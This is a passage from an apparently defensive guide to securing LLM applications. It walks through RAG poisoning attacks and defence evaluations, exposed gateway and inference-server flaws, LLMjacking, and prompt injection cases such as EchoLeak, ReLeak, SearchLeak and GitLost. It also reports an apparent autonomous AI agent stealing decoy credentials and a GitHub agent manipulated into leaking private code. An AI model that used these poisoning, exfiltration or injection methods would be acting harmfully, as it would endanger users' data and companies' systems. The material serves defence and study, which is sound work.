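Suppose an attacker adds a chunk to the refund example that tells customers to claim refunds by calling a number the attacker controls. The chunk's embedding is (0.96, 0.28), which also has length 1.

| Chunk | Embedding | Similarity to the question | Retrieved when *k* = 2 |
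|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: call this number | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | Yes, first |
| Honest: 30-day return period | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | Yes, second |
| Honest: how the company pays refunds | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | No |

The planted chunk ranks first and pushes the chunk that would have contradicted it out of the results. The model receives a correct return period and false instructions for making a claim, and nothing indicates that different people wrote them.

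An attacker can easily get a high similarity score for planted text. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) builds the text from two parts. The first makes it resemble the question closely enough for the database to retrieve it, and the second leads the model to the attacker's answer. An attacker who knows nothing about the embedding model can simply use the expected question as the first part. The text can also include instructions to the model, but it doesn't need them, and a plain false statement is harder to spot.

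Zou and colleagues planted five texts per target question in a database of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages and got the answer they wanted for 97% of those questions. The size of the database hardly matters, because a planted text competes only with the few original passages that are close to the question.

A larger database may be harder to poison when its honest passages cover the same subject as the planted one. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a reproduction in which the attack grew weaker as the database went from tens of documents to more than a thousand. Both results can be true, since a false refund policy would compete with added documents on refunds but not with added documents on ovens.

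According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the 2024 attack works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved. Planted texts written for the same purpose also tend to resemble each other, and some defences look for such clusters. The paper's own attack, CorruptRAG, needs only one planted text per question.

In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed an attack to get past those defences. It uses five passages, of which four support the false answer in different styles and one casts doubt on the evidence for the true answer. They tested it on 100 questions from each of two datasets, with databases of 2.7 and 5.2 million passages. An attack counted as successful only if the reply contained the false answer and left out the true one. The table gives averages over three open-weight models on the larger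 database, for an attacker with no access to the retriever.

| Defence | How it works | PoisonedRAG succeeds | Divide and Doubt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 91% |
| TrustRAG | Looks for clusters of similar passages, then has an LLM assess the rest | 2% | 29% |
| RAGuard | Removes passages with unlikely wording or a suspiciously close match to the question | 6% | 64% |
| Astute RAG | Weighs the passages against what the model already knows | 48% | 63% |
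| RAGDefender | Groups passages and compares their similarity | 92% | 91% |

TrustRAG is the best of these defences by a wide margin, but the new attack still beats it in more than a quarter of cases. The test was hard on the defences because the attacker planted five passages and the system retrieved five. If all five planted passages were retrieved, a filter that compares passages had no genuine one to compare them with, which may be why RAGDefender did not help. Chen and colleagues did not test proprietary models, so the rates might differ for the model that the appliance company rents.

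Success rates also leave out the damage a defence can do. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran the same questions with and without planted text, and with and without a defence. Existing defences stopped some attacks but also caused the attacker's answer to appear in cases where it had not appeared without them. A team testing a filter should therefore measure both how many attacks it stops and how often the assistant answers ordinary questions correctly.

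A newer defence, *RAGuard* (2026), which seems unrelated to the one of the same name in the table, reports a small loss of this kind. With a tenth of the database poisoned, it stopped every measured attack, and the right passage was among the top five for 31.4% of questions, down from 31.8%. But the attack in that test succeeded just 10% of the time with no defence, so it was much weaker than either attack in the table.

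Because these filters are so unreliable, it makes more sense to control who can add text. At the appliance company, that means anyone who can edit a help page, any supplier whose manuals the company ingests, and anyone who holds the ingestion job's credentials. If the company also ingested product reviews, every customer could add text too. The job should read only from approved locations. Each chunk should carry a record of its source and version, so that staff who find one false passage can remove everything else from the same source. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists a system, D-RAG, that builds in such records.

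An attacker can also tamper with the embedding model. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database* (2026) describes attacks in which the altered model gives any text containing a trigger word an embedding close to a target the attacker chose. A company that downloads its embedding model should check where the file came from, as it would with an LLM.

### How a chunk loses its document's permissions

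Suppose the appliance company gives its repair staff their own assistant and adds the internal file server to the nightly ingestion. One folder holds draft recall notices that only the legal team may open. The ingestion job needs an account that can read every folder, so it also cuts these notices into chunks and writes them to the vector database, but it doesn't copy the file server's access list. When a technician asks about known faults in a dishwasher, a draft notice is the best match and the assistant quotes from it, even though nobody has broken in and every component has worked as designed.

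Telling the model to keep recall notices confidential would not fix this. In the Cloud Security Alliance's authorisation guidance, access decisions always belong outside the LLM, and the component that holds the data checks the user's rights before any text reaches the model. The database can make that check only if each chunk carries its document's access list as metadata. The job also has to update the list whenever someone changes the original. If it runs once a night, an employee who loses access to a folder in the morning can still query its contents until the next run.

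A team can enforce the list at different points.

| Method | How it works | Main advantage | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before search | The database searches only chunks that this user may read | Restricted text never leaves the database | Narrow filters can slow the search or make it miss good matches; a missing or outdated label causes a leak |
| Filter after search | The database returns its best matches and the application server discards what the user may not read | Works with any database, and can check current rights at the source | Few or no chunks may remain; restricted text reaches the application server, so one bug can expose it |
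| Separate index per customer | Each customer's chunks sit in their own index, ideally with their own credentials | A faulty filter cannot mix customers | Shared documents need a copy in every index; somebody must maintain all the indexes; people within one customer still share everything |

Filtering results by permission after the search can leave few or none. If a technician is allowed to read one document in ten and the database returns five chunks, the chance that none is readable is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, assuming that permissions are unrelated to the question. To get five readable chunks on average, the server would have to fetch 50.

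Storing a separate copy of shared documents for each customer also takes space. An embedding of 1,536 numbers takes about 6 kilobytes at 4 bytes per number, so 10,000 shared chunks need about 61 megabytes. Copies for a thousand customers would need 61 gigabytes, not counting the text. Separate copies are practical for a company with twenty business customers whose data must never mix, but wasteful for one whose customers all read the same manuals.

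For the staff assistant, filtering before search is the best default, with a second check against the file server for the most sensitive folders. The public web chat needs no filter if its index contains only documents that anyone may read, which is a good reason to give it a separate index. The survey names AC-RAG, a research system that enforces finer access rules on retrieved text.

A cache can bypass any of these methods. To save money, some systems store answers and reuse them when a similar question comes in. If the system caches its answer to a lawyer's question about a recall, a technician who asks a similar question may get the same answer without any search. The Cloud Security Alliance advises against caching answers that draw on restricted data.

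OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, covers most of these problems in one entry of its 2025 Top 10 for LLM applications, number eight, "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses". The entry groups unauthorised access, leaks between users of a shared database, inversion and poisoning, and recommends permission-aware databases with strict partitions between groups of users. It works well as a checklist, but the problems need different controls, since even a perfect permission filter would still let users retrieve a false help page that everyone is allowed to read.

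### Databases open to the internet

None of these filters helps if a stranger can connect to the database directly. In August 2024, the security company Legit Security reported finding about 30 vector database servers on the public internet that held corporate or private data and required no login. The count is old and doesn't show what share of all vector databases were open.

Attackers can also bypass a login. In November 2025 the developers of Milvus, a widely used open-source vector database, disclosed a flaw (CVE-2025-64513) in its proxy, the component that receives outside requests and checks who sent them. The proxy skipped this check when a field in the request marked it as coming from another part of Milvus. Any caller could fill in that field, so an attacker without an account could gain administrator rights and read, change or delete everything in the database. Versions 2.4.24,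 2.5.21 and 2.6.5 fix the flaw.

A network rule would have helped against this flaw. In the support assistant, only the application server and the ingestion job need to reach the vector database, so the company can block all other connections. An attacker would then have to take over one of those two machines before using the flaw. Access labels on the chunks would not have helped, because anyone with administrator access can bypass or rewrite them.

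### One protect surface or three?

The source documents, the ingestion job and the vector database hold much of the same text, which is an argument for defending them together. But Zhou and colleagues say a system should trust retrieved third-party documents less than either the system prompt or the user's words. A chunk from the legal department and a chunk from a supplier look alike in the database, so a team has to decide how far to trust each document at its source.

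Damage also spreads mostly from the documents to the vector database. Anyone who changes a help page changes the database that night without breaking into it, but someone who takes over the database can't alter the help pages as long as the ingestion job's account can only read them. The documents and the database also have different owners, since the people who write manuals and legal notices don't run the database, and many of the documents were in use before the assistant existed.

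The support assistant has two protect surfaces. The first is the source documents, with policies on who may edit and approve them, and it probably exists already. The ingestion job and the vector database can stay together in the second. If the database is damaged, the team can rebuild it from the documents, as long as the team keeps earlier versions of them.

The job should be treated as its own protect surface once it can read much more than it puts in any one database. After the internal file server is added, the job's account can open every folder in the company, including ones that the public web chat must never search. An intruder who took over the job would then gain far more than the vector database, and the company would have three surfaces to defend. The company could avoid adding the third by running two jobs with separate accounts, one for public documents and one for internal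 ones.

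## What does control of an API endpoint give an attacker?

Most parts of an LLM system have API endpoints, including the vector database, which accepts searches through one. An attacker who takes control of an endpoint can use the credentials and connections of the program behind it. In a chat application, these might give access to customers' orders. In an AI gateway, they can give access to every model account the company has, and sometimes to the cloud account in which the gateway runs.

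### Four kinds of endpoint

| Endpoint | What the program behind it holds | What a caller can do | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application's own API | Customers' sessions, and credentials for data and tools | Ask questions, look up orders, perhaps read past chats | The address that the web chat calls |
| AI gateway | Keys to model providers, spending limits, the text of requests and answers as they pass | Run any model the company pays for | The address that the application server and the ingestion job call |
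| Inference server | Model weights, and the prompts it is working on | Run the model, and on some servers add, copy or delete models | None, since the provider runs the model |
| Administrative or MCP endpoint | Settings and keys, or connections to tools | Change how the system works, or run tools directly | The management addresses of the gateway and the vector database |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools, each with a description that a model can read. The appliance company has no MCP server because its application server runs the order lookup itself.

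An application's API usually fails when it doesn't check who is calling it, as with Lilli's open endpoints. The damage then depends on what the application's own credentials allow. The other endpoints in the table are meant for programs and administrators, so an outsider who reaches one may face few further checks. One program can offer several kinds of endpoint at the same address, so a team should list endpoints by what a caller can do there, not just by machine.

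### How a gateway can open the rest of the cloud

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that connects to more than 100 model providers through a single interface. The cloud security company Wiz finds LiteLLM in about a third of the cloud environments it has data on. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), a study for Wiz, examined 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. About 295 of them (9.6%) required no login or accepted the default master key, which anyone can look up.

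Anyone who holds the master key to a LiteLLM gateway has administrator rights. Until a recent fix, LiteLLM also gave those rights to every caller if nobody had set up authentication.

Wiz wanted to know whether an attacker with those rights could do more than run up a bill. Its researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for places where LiteLLM runs or forwards whatever a caller supplies. They found a route from the gateway to the machine underneath it:

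1. The attacker enters as an administrator, with the default key or with none.
2. The attacker adds a custom guardrail. Guardrails are filters on the text going to and from a model, and LiteLLM lets administrators write their own as program code.
3. The server runs this code with full control of the machine (CVE-2026-59821).
4. The attacker can now read the provider keys and passing prompts, and can use whatever access the machine has to the rest of the company's cloud.

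The attacker could also get cloud credentials without running any code. LiteLLM can forward requests to an address that an administrator chooses, and it doesn't check where that address leads. Cloud machines commonly fetch temporary credentials from an internal address that outsiders can't reach, but the attacker could have the gateway fetch them. LiteLLM's developers have fixed the guardrail flaw but not this one. It doesn't count as a vulnerability, presumably because only administrators are supposed to have access to the feature.

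A separate flaw affected the login check for tools (CVE-2026-59822). LiteLLM relays requests to MCP servers, and callers identify themselves with either a LiteLLM key or a token from an outside service such as GitHub. LiteLLM can't verify the outside tokens itself. When a token failed the normal check, LiteLLM treated it as an outside token and let the caller in with an empty identity, so a caller with a made-up token could get in too. Programmers call this failing open, meaning that an error in a check lets the request through.

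Through this flaw, an attacker with an empty identity could use any MCP server that the company had opened to all users, but wouldn't become an administrator. LiteLLM's documentation recommends that setting for internal knowledge bases and calendars, which it describes as low-risk. That may be true when only employees have access, but not when strangers do too. The attacker could run queries if a database tool were open to all users, and read the company's code if a GitHub tool were.

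Wiz confirmed that the MCP flaw worked on hundreds of public gateways and saw attackers using it against decoys. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. A patch is also available for this flaw.

The 9.6% applies only to gateways that a stranger can reach, since the scan doesn't include those on companies' internal networks. Some of the 295 may also have been test machines with no valuable keys. Still, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked*, reported in July that attackers were using gateways connected to Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, to mine cryptocurrency. Mining needs only the gateway's computing power, not the models.

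### LLMjacking

LLMjacking means using stolen credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. An attacker can do this with a copy of one key, without controlling a gateway.

In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) observed credential thieves using honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to watch attackers. The honeypots offered settings files like those developers sometimes publish by accident, with Amazon cloud credentials inside. The credentials had no permissions, but any attempt to use them triggered an alert.

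On 29 August 2026, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials. Ten seconds later it sent Bedrock the first of 19 requests for Amazon's cheapest text model. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels took another set and tried the same model ten seconds later, but Amazon refused every request from both machines.

The thief took access to the cheapest model, so its abilities were unlikely to be the aim. hrbrmstr thinks the thief may have been testing the credentials before selling them, but could also have wanted cheap capacity or a first look at what else the credentials would open. The thief's program searched for the files in which Claude, Cursor and other AI tools store their keys. It also posed as AI companies' web crawlers, which many websites let through.

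Because the decoys were designed to give the files away, the test shows how quickly a thief uses a credential, not how often companies leak one. It also can't show whether the machines belonged to one person or several. But ten seconds is too short for most defences that rely on somebody noticing the theft. If a company replaces its keys every night, a key that leaks at nine in the morning works for the rest of the day.

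### What leaks from an inference server

A company that runs its own models needs an inference server, and Ollama is among the most popular. By default, it doesn't require a login. That does little harm on a developer's laptop, but if the server accepts connections from the internet, anyone can use the model for free. A stranger could probably also copy a model the company had fine-tuned, because Ollama has a feature for publishing models to other servers.

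In May 2026, the security company Cyera reported a flaw in Ollama that also exposed users' conversations (CVE-2026-7482). According to *Bleeding Llama* (2026), Ollama did not check whether a model file contained as much data as it declared. If a file overstated its size, Ollama read into neighbouring memory while converting the model and saved what it found in the new model file. An attacker could then publish that file to their own server. The attack took three requests, none of which needed a login.

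The memory might contain users' messages, system prompts and environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts and often include API keys. Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers are on the public internet. Many probably belong to hobbyists, and any running version 0.17.1 or later are safe from this flaw, according to the official description quoted in The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026).

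An attacker gets less from this leak than from control of a gateway. The leak exposes pieces of whatever is in Ollama's memory at the time, and the attacker can't choose which pieces but can try again. The server may have no provider keys, since it runs the model itself. A gateway holds those keys for as long as it operates, and someone who controls it can also record future prompts, raise spending limits and use the connected tools. The main loss from an inference server is therefore likely to be confidential text, while a gateway can also give continuing access to other systems. However, if a powerful cloud key has been carelessly left in Ollama's environment variables, an attacker who steals it would gain just as much access.

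### Amazon's decoys

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs MadPot, a network of tens of thousands of honeypots. On 3 December 2026, AWS published a review of 12 months of activity on the network, including attacks on decoys that imitated inference servers, gateways and MCP servers. *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the decoys recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software between January and March 2026, and 6.2 million between July and September. These attempts rose ninefold, while attempts against all other technologies grew by about 80%.

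These figures count attempts against decoys, not successful break-ins. A single busy scanner can account for many of them, and the total also grows when attackers have more flaws to try. Nearly half of the exploits aimed at AI software in 2026 used vulnerabilities that had become public that year. The starting point was also low, since 6.2 million attempts in a quarter is about 67,000 a day in a network that records nearly 2 billion interactions a day. The figures are good evidence that attackers are now much more interested in AI software, but they don't show how likely a particular company is to lose anything.

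Attackers also find new AI systems sooner. In 2024, an exploit for AI software took a median of 19.5 hours to reach a new decoy. By 2026, the median was 107 minutes, and the fastest exploit arrived in 87 seconds. Attackers may only be starting to find AI software as quickly as they find other systems. In an older post about MadPot, AWS said that scanners found a new decoy within about 90 seconds and that attempts to break in began about three minutes later on average. The AWS figures cover attacks of any kind, so they aren't strictly comparable. At either speed, a login added the day after launch would typically come after the first attempted attack.

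One decoy imitated an MCP server with tools for fetching cloud credentials and running commands. A visitor requested the list of tools and, 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions, used the credential tool to take the fake credentials. It tested them within ten seconds and opened a second connection to the machine. Over 12.7 minutes it carried out 94 actions without a syntax error. It set up persistent access, mapped storage and user accounts, requested a Bedrock key and tried five ways of getting data out, switching when one failed.

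AWS believes with "moderate confidence" that the visitor was an autonomous AI agent. Antipov (2026), in *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации*, gives the timing behind this judgement. About a quarter of the actions came less than half a second apart, too fast for a person. The longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the visitor changed tactics, as if it were working out a new plan. AWS also argues that an ordinary script could not have used tools it had never encountered.

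That last argument is weaker than it looks, because MCP tool lists follow a standard format and a script could search them for words such as "credentials". Faisal (2026) notes in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* that AWS accepts a carefully written script could be as fast. The pauses and changes of method are harder to explain with a script. Moses, on AWS's security blog, gives separate evidence that attackers use agents, describing requests that AI agents sent to MadPot in October and November 2026 that included the agents' records of criminal campaigns. No AWS customer suffered a breach in the 94-action case, and a decoy that offers credentials to anyone is an easier target than most real servers.

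Attackers seem to have become interested in MCP servers only recently. mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) discusses three kinds of MCP decoy that the security company GreyNoise put online, including one with a deliberately exposed key. None attracted an attack specific to MCP. Between May and July 2026, other researchers ran an MCP decoy without a login, and OffSeq, a site that collects threat reports, summarises the results. About 1,000 sources reached the decoy, 596 communicated with it over MCP, and 24 exploited it. Somebody later tried three stolen credentials on a live AWS account, twice to run models on Bedrock. The two sets of decoys differed, so the change may be smaller than it appears, but in the second test alone, tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July.

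### Old faults and new ones

Most of the flaws in these cases would be familiar to anyone who secures websites.

| Fault | Case | Older equivalent | What the LLM system changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default key or no login | LiteLLM, Ollama | Routers with factory passwords | One key can open accounts with several model providers |
| Login check that fails open | LiteLLM's MCP endpoint | Any login code that treats an error as success | The caller gets tools that the company set up for a model |
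| Server fetches any address it receives | LiteLLM's forwarding feature | Server-side request forgery, a common web flaw | Very little |
| Program reads past the end of its data | Ollama | Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that leaked web servers' memory | The memory contains people's conversations with a model |
| False tool descriptions | A decoy MCP server | No close one | A model may obey text in the description |

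In the last case, from Amazon's research, a visitor tried to write fake tool definitions with hidden instructions for any agent that read them, including one to send credentials to an outside server. The visitor seemed to be testing the method, and AWS saw no agent read the definitions. Because this is prompt injection, an ordinary login can keep a stranger from planting the text but can't make a model ignore it.

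Another difference is that an attacker can benefit from a model request even if it reveals nothing confidential. AWS also saw someone use a decoy model server to direct a team of AI agents, whose tasks included guessing passwords and planning cryptocurrency fraud. An open inference server with no confidential data could do the same work for a criminal, and its owner would pay for the electricity.

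### Which controls would have helped

Most of the remedies are old because most of the faults are. The table below applies five of these remedies to four of the cases.

| Control | Default key on a gateway | LiteLLM's MCP flaw | Ollama's memory leak | Stolen cloud key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block connections from the internet | Keeps strangers out | Keeps strangers out | Keeps strangers out | No effect on a key already stolen |
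| Require a strong, unique login | Prevents it | No effect, unless a separate program checks the login first | Keeps strangers out | No effect |
| Install updates | Fixes the guardrail flaw but not the weak key | Fixes it | Fixes it | No effect |
| Allow outgoing connections only to listed addresses | Can limit theft of data and credentials | Limits some tools | Blocks the route that Cyera describes | No effect |
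| Give each credential few permissions | Limits damage to the rest of the cloud | Limits what the tools can do | Limits the use of any leaked key | Limits or prevents misuse |

Blocking connections from the internet works in three of the four cases, even if nobody knows about the flaw in advance. Narrow permissions help to some degree in all four. Teams should prioritize these two controls and have them in place before starting a new server. AWS gives similar advice, recommending authentication on every endpoint and temporary credentials.

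Internet scans and honeypots record only attacks on machines that strangers can reach, so they are biased in favor of network rules. They provide little evidence about an attacker who has already taken over an employee's laptop or the application server. Cyera addresses that situation by recommending a login for Ollama even inside the company and keeping it on an isolated part of the network.

The cases also suggest two measures that take less effort. A team can send every endpoint an invalid token and confirm that the endpoint refuses it, a test that would have revealed LiteLLM's MCP flaw. It can also leave fake credentials where a thief would look, as hrbrmstr did, and set an alert for their use. If a thief tries them within ten seconds, the team is alerted just as quickly, perhaps before the thief finds anything real.

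### Does a gateway concentrate risk or control?

After Wiz's findings, a company might reasonably question whether it should have a gateway. A gateway collects keys that would otherwise be on separate machines, so one break-in can expose all of them and everyone's prompts. It is also one more program to secure, and attackers have tampered with the packages companies use to install LiteLLM.

The alternative is to give each application its own provider key, often in the kind of file that hrbrmstr's thief was looking for. Suppose ten applications each hold one key, and each has an independent 2% chance of a break-in during a year. The chance that at least one key leaks is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If a gateway with the same 2% risk holds all ten keys, leaks are much rarer, but each one exposes all ten. The expected number of leaked keys is 0.2 a year in both cases.

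Moving the keys to a gateway doesn't reduce the expected loss unless the gateway is harder to break into than an ordinary application server. It can be, because it doesn't need to be accessible to the public and one team can look after it. The company can also give each application a gateway key with its own spending limit, and cancel that key without disturbing the others. An intruder in one application could still run models through the gateway, but only up to that limit. But every extra gateway feature gives an intruder more to exploit. LiteLLM's guardrail code and tool connections turned a billing problem into control of a machine and access to company data.

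Neither Wiz nor Amazon compared companies with and without gateways, so the decision to use one rests on reasoning rather than measured losses. A gateway seems worth having if it is private, has its own strong keys and runs with few cloud permissions, but one that faces the internet with a default key is worse than no gateway.

The appliance company has only two programs that call a model, so its gateway brings a modest benefit, mainly by keeping the provider's key off the public-facing application server. The company should let only those two programs connect to the gateway, and only a few administrators reach its management address, from a separate network. It should turn off any features it doesn't need, including MCP and custom guardrail code. It should also set a spending limit with the model provider, because an intruder with administrator rights could raise any limit set in the gateway.

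## Is the prompt interface an asset to protect or only a way in?

A prompt interface is any channel through which text reaches the model's input, including chat boxes, files and retrieved documents. The Cloud Security Alliance lists it as a protect surface, although it looks more like part of the attack surface. A protect surface holds something whose loss would seriously harm a company, and the appliance company's text box is not itself worth stealing.

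The entry makes more sense if a team separates three things at the interface: the channel that carries the text, the system prompt, and the record of conversations.

| Part | If it loses confidentiality | If it loses integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | A stranger reads questions and answers as they pass | The model receives a stranger's text as if the user or the company had sent it |
| System prompt | A competitor or attacker learns the company's instructions | An intruder changes what the assistant tells every customer |
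| Conversation record | Customers' personal details leak | Someone alters the evidence in a complaint, or plants text that the assistant later reads back |

The system prompt and the record are ordinary assets. The channel is mainly a way in, but losing control of it is also harmful in itself. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. The attack began when a user asked Copilot about a malicious document. The attacker could then send prompts into the user's chat session, read the replies and decide what to ask next, so the channel had lost both its integrity and its confidentiality.

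### Why a model can't separate instructions from data

The system prompt, the user's question and any retrieved passages reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts each new token from all the tokens before it. *Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) explains that this process does not assign different levels of trust to different parts of the text.

Developers insert markers to show where each party's text begins, and they train models to give the system prompt priority. But the markers are tokens too, and the priority is only learned in training, so unusual wording can override it. With a database, by contrast, a program can send a command and a customer's search text separately, and the database will never run the search text as a command. This is the standard remedy for SQL injection, and language models have no equivalent.

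Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In direct injection, the person using the assistant types the instructions. A customer might tell the support assistant to ignore its rules and approve a refund. In indirect injection, someone else puts the instructions in an email, web page or document that the system later adds to the model's input. The user is then usually the victim, and the attacker may never have had an account.

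This difference affects which controls help. A company can limit or close a direct attacker's account, but an indirect attacker acts through the victim's session, with whatever access the victim has.

Some attacks don't fit neatly into either type. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link to Copilot's search page with a prompt in its URL. When an employee clicked it, Copilot ran the prompt as if the employee had typed it. The attacker's words arrived through the channel meant for the user, so a team that trusted user input more than documents would have trusted the attacker's prompt. A team should therefore record who could have written each piece of text as well as which channel it came through.

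### EchoLeak, from email to data loss

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was an indirect prompt injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot. Only an organisation's employees could use Copilot, but it could read their emails, and anyone could email them. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found the vulnerability and describe it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025).

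The attacker sent an employee an email with hidden instructions and waited for the employee to ask Copilot a work question. Copilot would then add the email to its input, along with internal documents. The researchers made this more likely by writing a long email with sections on common subjects, such as leave and staff onboarding, so that it would match many questions.

| Stage | Component that failed | Why it failed |
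|---|---|---|
| Copilot screens the email | The classifier, a filter that looks for prompt injection | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Copilot gathers material for an answer | Retrieval | It put a stranger's email in the same input as confidential company data |
| Copilot writes the answer | The model | It followed the email's instructions to find the most sensitive information and put it in a web address |
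| Copilot checks the answer | The link filter | It removed outside links written in the usual format but missed a less common one |
| The employee's browser displays the answer | The content security policy, a list of sites from which the page may load images | The list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address a caller gave it |
| The employee looks at the sources | Source references | The email had told Copilot not to mention it |

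The web address contained the stolen data and pointed to an image on the attacker's server. Browsers load images automatically, so the employee's browser requested the image through the Teams service, which sent the request, including the stolen data, to the attacker's server. The employee did not have to click on anything.

That was the main advance on earlier attacks. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot attack from February 2024 that also began with an email and searched the victim's inbox, but the victim had to click a link to send the data out. Microsoft fixed that vulnerability in July 2024.

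In the later case, according to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public in June. Their analysis relies heavily on Aim's report, so it doesn't independently confirm each step, but Microsoft's fix and security advisory confirm the flaw itself. Its severity is less clear. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

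Ravia says that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. The appliance company is in a better position because it wrote its assistant's application server and chat page and can change both. A company that buys a finished assistant depends on the vendor for most of the components in the table.

### New ways out in 2026

Microsoft closed the routes that EchoLeak used, but the same research team, now part of Cato Networks, found three more. They disclosed these on 3 December 2026 under the name ReLeak. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes how each attack began with an unread email and an ordinary question to Copilot, and then sent the data out by a different route:

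- Copilot put confidential information in an image address, and Microsoft's Bing service fetched the image from the attacker's server.
- Copilot saved an Office or PDF file containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's background processing later opened the link.
- Copilot ran program code that got around the limits on its network access and sent the data directly.

Microsoft's injection filter did not stop any of the three. Cato reported them between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft finished fixing them on 15 November. Cato knows of no affected customers.

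SearchLeak, which Varonis disclosed in June 2026, also sent data out through Bing. Copilot had a check that made images in an answer harmless, but it ran only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, but Cato reported another route through Bing within weeks of Varonis's disclosure. The two attacks may have used different Bing features, but in both cases Copilot's page trusted a Microsoft service that would contact an outside address on request.

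These repairs closed particular ways for data to leave, but the model can still follow a stranger's instructions, so each new feature that can contact the outside world may add another. Faisal makes this point about Copilot's growing ability to display images, write files and run code. A company that adds such a feature should check where the feature can send data before customers use it.

### When are correct access rights enough?

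The Cloud Security Alliance argues that in a zero trust design, prompt injection becomes "a nuisance instead of a breach". An attacker may control what the model writes but shouldn't have authority to read the data.

This is a good argument when the model has more access than the person who can influence it. *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* (Cross, 2026) describes GitLost, a flaw that the security company Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. GitHub stores companies' program code and offers AI agents that respond to issues, which are public reports about a project. The agent in this case could read all of an organisation's private code, so a stranger could get it to reveal that code by opening an issue on a public project. The agent refused at first but complied when the researchers added the word "Additionally".

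An agent that could read only public projects would have had nothing secret to reveal, however the attacker phrased the request. Likewise, if the application server checks that each order belongs to the logged-in customer, nobody can get someone else's address by persuading the model to ask for it.

The argument fails for EchoLeak because the employee was entitled to read the data, and so was Copilot when it worked for that employee. Even perfect access rights would have allowed every read. The breach occurred when the data left the company.

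The support assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose a supplier's manual contains hidden instructions to add the customer's address to an image link. The customer asks about a delivery, the application server correctly looks up that customer's order, and the model writes the link. If the chat page loads the image, the supplier receives the address, even though nobody has read a record without permission.

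In the blog post *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of data theft. A support assistant needs customers' orders and can't easily avoid all outside text, so the way out is usually the easiest to remove. The company can set its chat page to display plain text and load images only from its own site, after checking that the site doesn't forward requests elsewhere. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon fixed a similar problem in its business assistant by no longer displaying links.

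A company can't always see data leaving through an LLM agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email directed the agent to visit a web address containing data from the inbox. The request came from OpenAI's machines, so it might not appear in the company's network logs or the user's browser. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. When an agent runs on the provider's machines, the provider has to restrict its outgoing requests, or the company has to decide which accounts it may connect to.

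Restricting access rights also limits how much data a breach exposes, even when it can't prevent the breach. Varonis points out that SearchLeak gave an attacker whatever the victim could reach, so an employee with access to salary files was a much more valuable victim than one without. A company can go further and limit the model's access to what each task needs. An assistant summarizing today's emails doesn't need to search every shared folder.

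The CSA's slogan is therefore too strong if it refers to access rights alone. Its full advice is better because it also includes checking any output that calls an API or sends data outside. Those checks would provide most of the protection in a case like EchoLeak.

### How well do filters and training work?

Many companies start with a filter that tries to detect injected instructions before they reach the model. Peh cites PromptArmor, which uses an ordinary LLM as the filter. On AgentDojo, a set of office tasks with planted attacks, PromptArmor missed fewer than 1% of injections and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless texts.

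Those are good results, but an attacker can try more than once. If a filter misses 1% of attacks and an attacker sends 100 differently worded emails, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming the attempts are independent. With a 1% false alarm rate, a company that receives 50,000 harmless emails a day would also block 500 of them.

Attackers who can study a defence do better than those who rely on chance. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks had succeeded against most of those defences.

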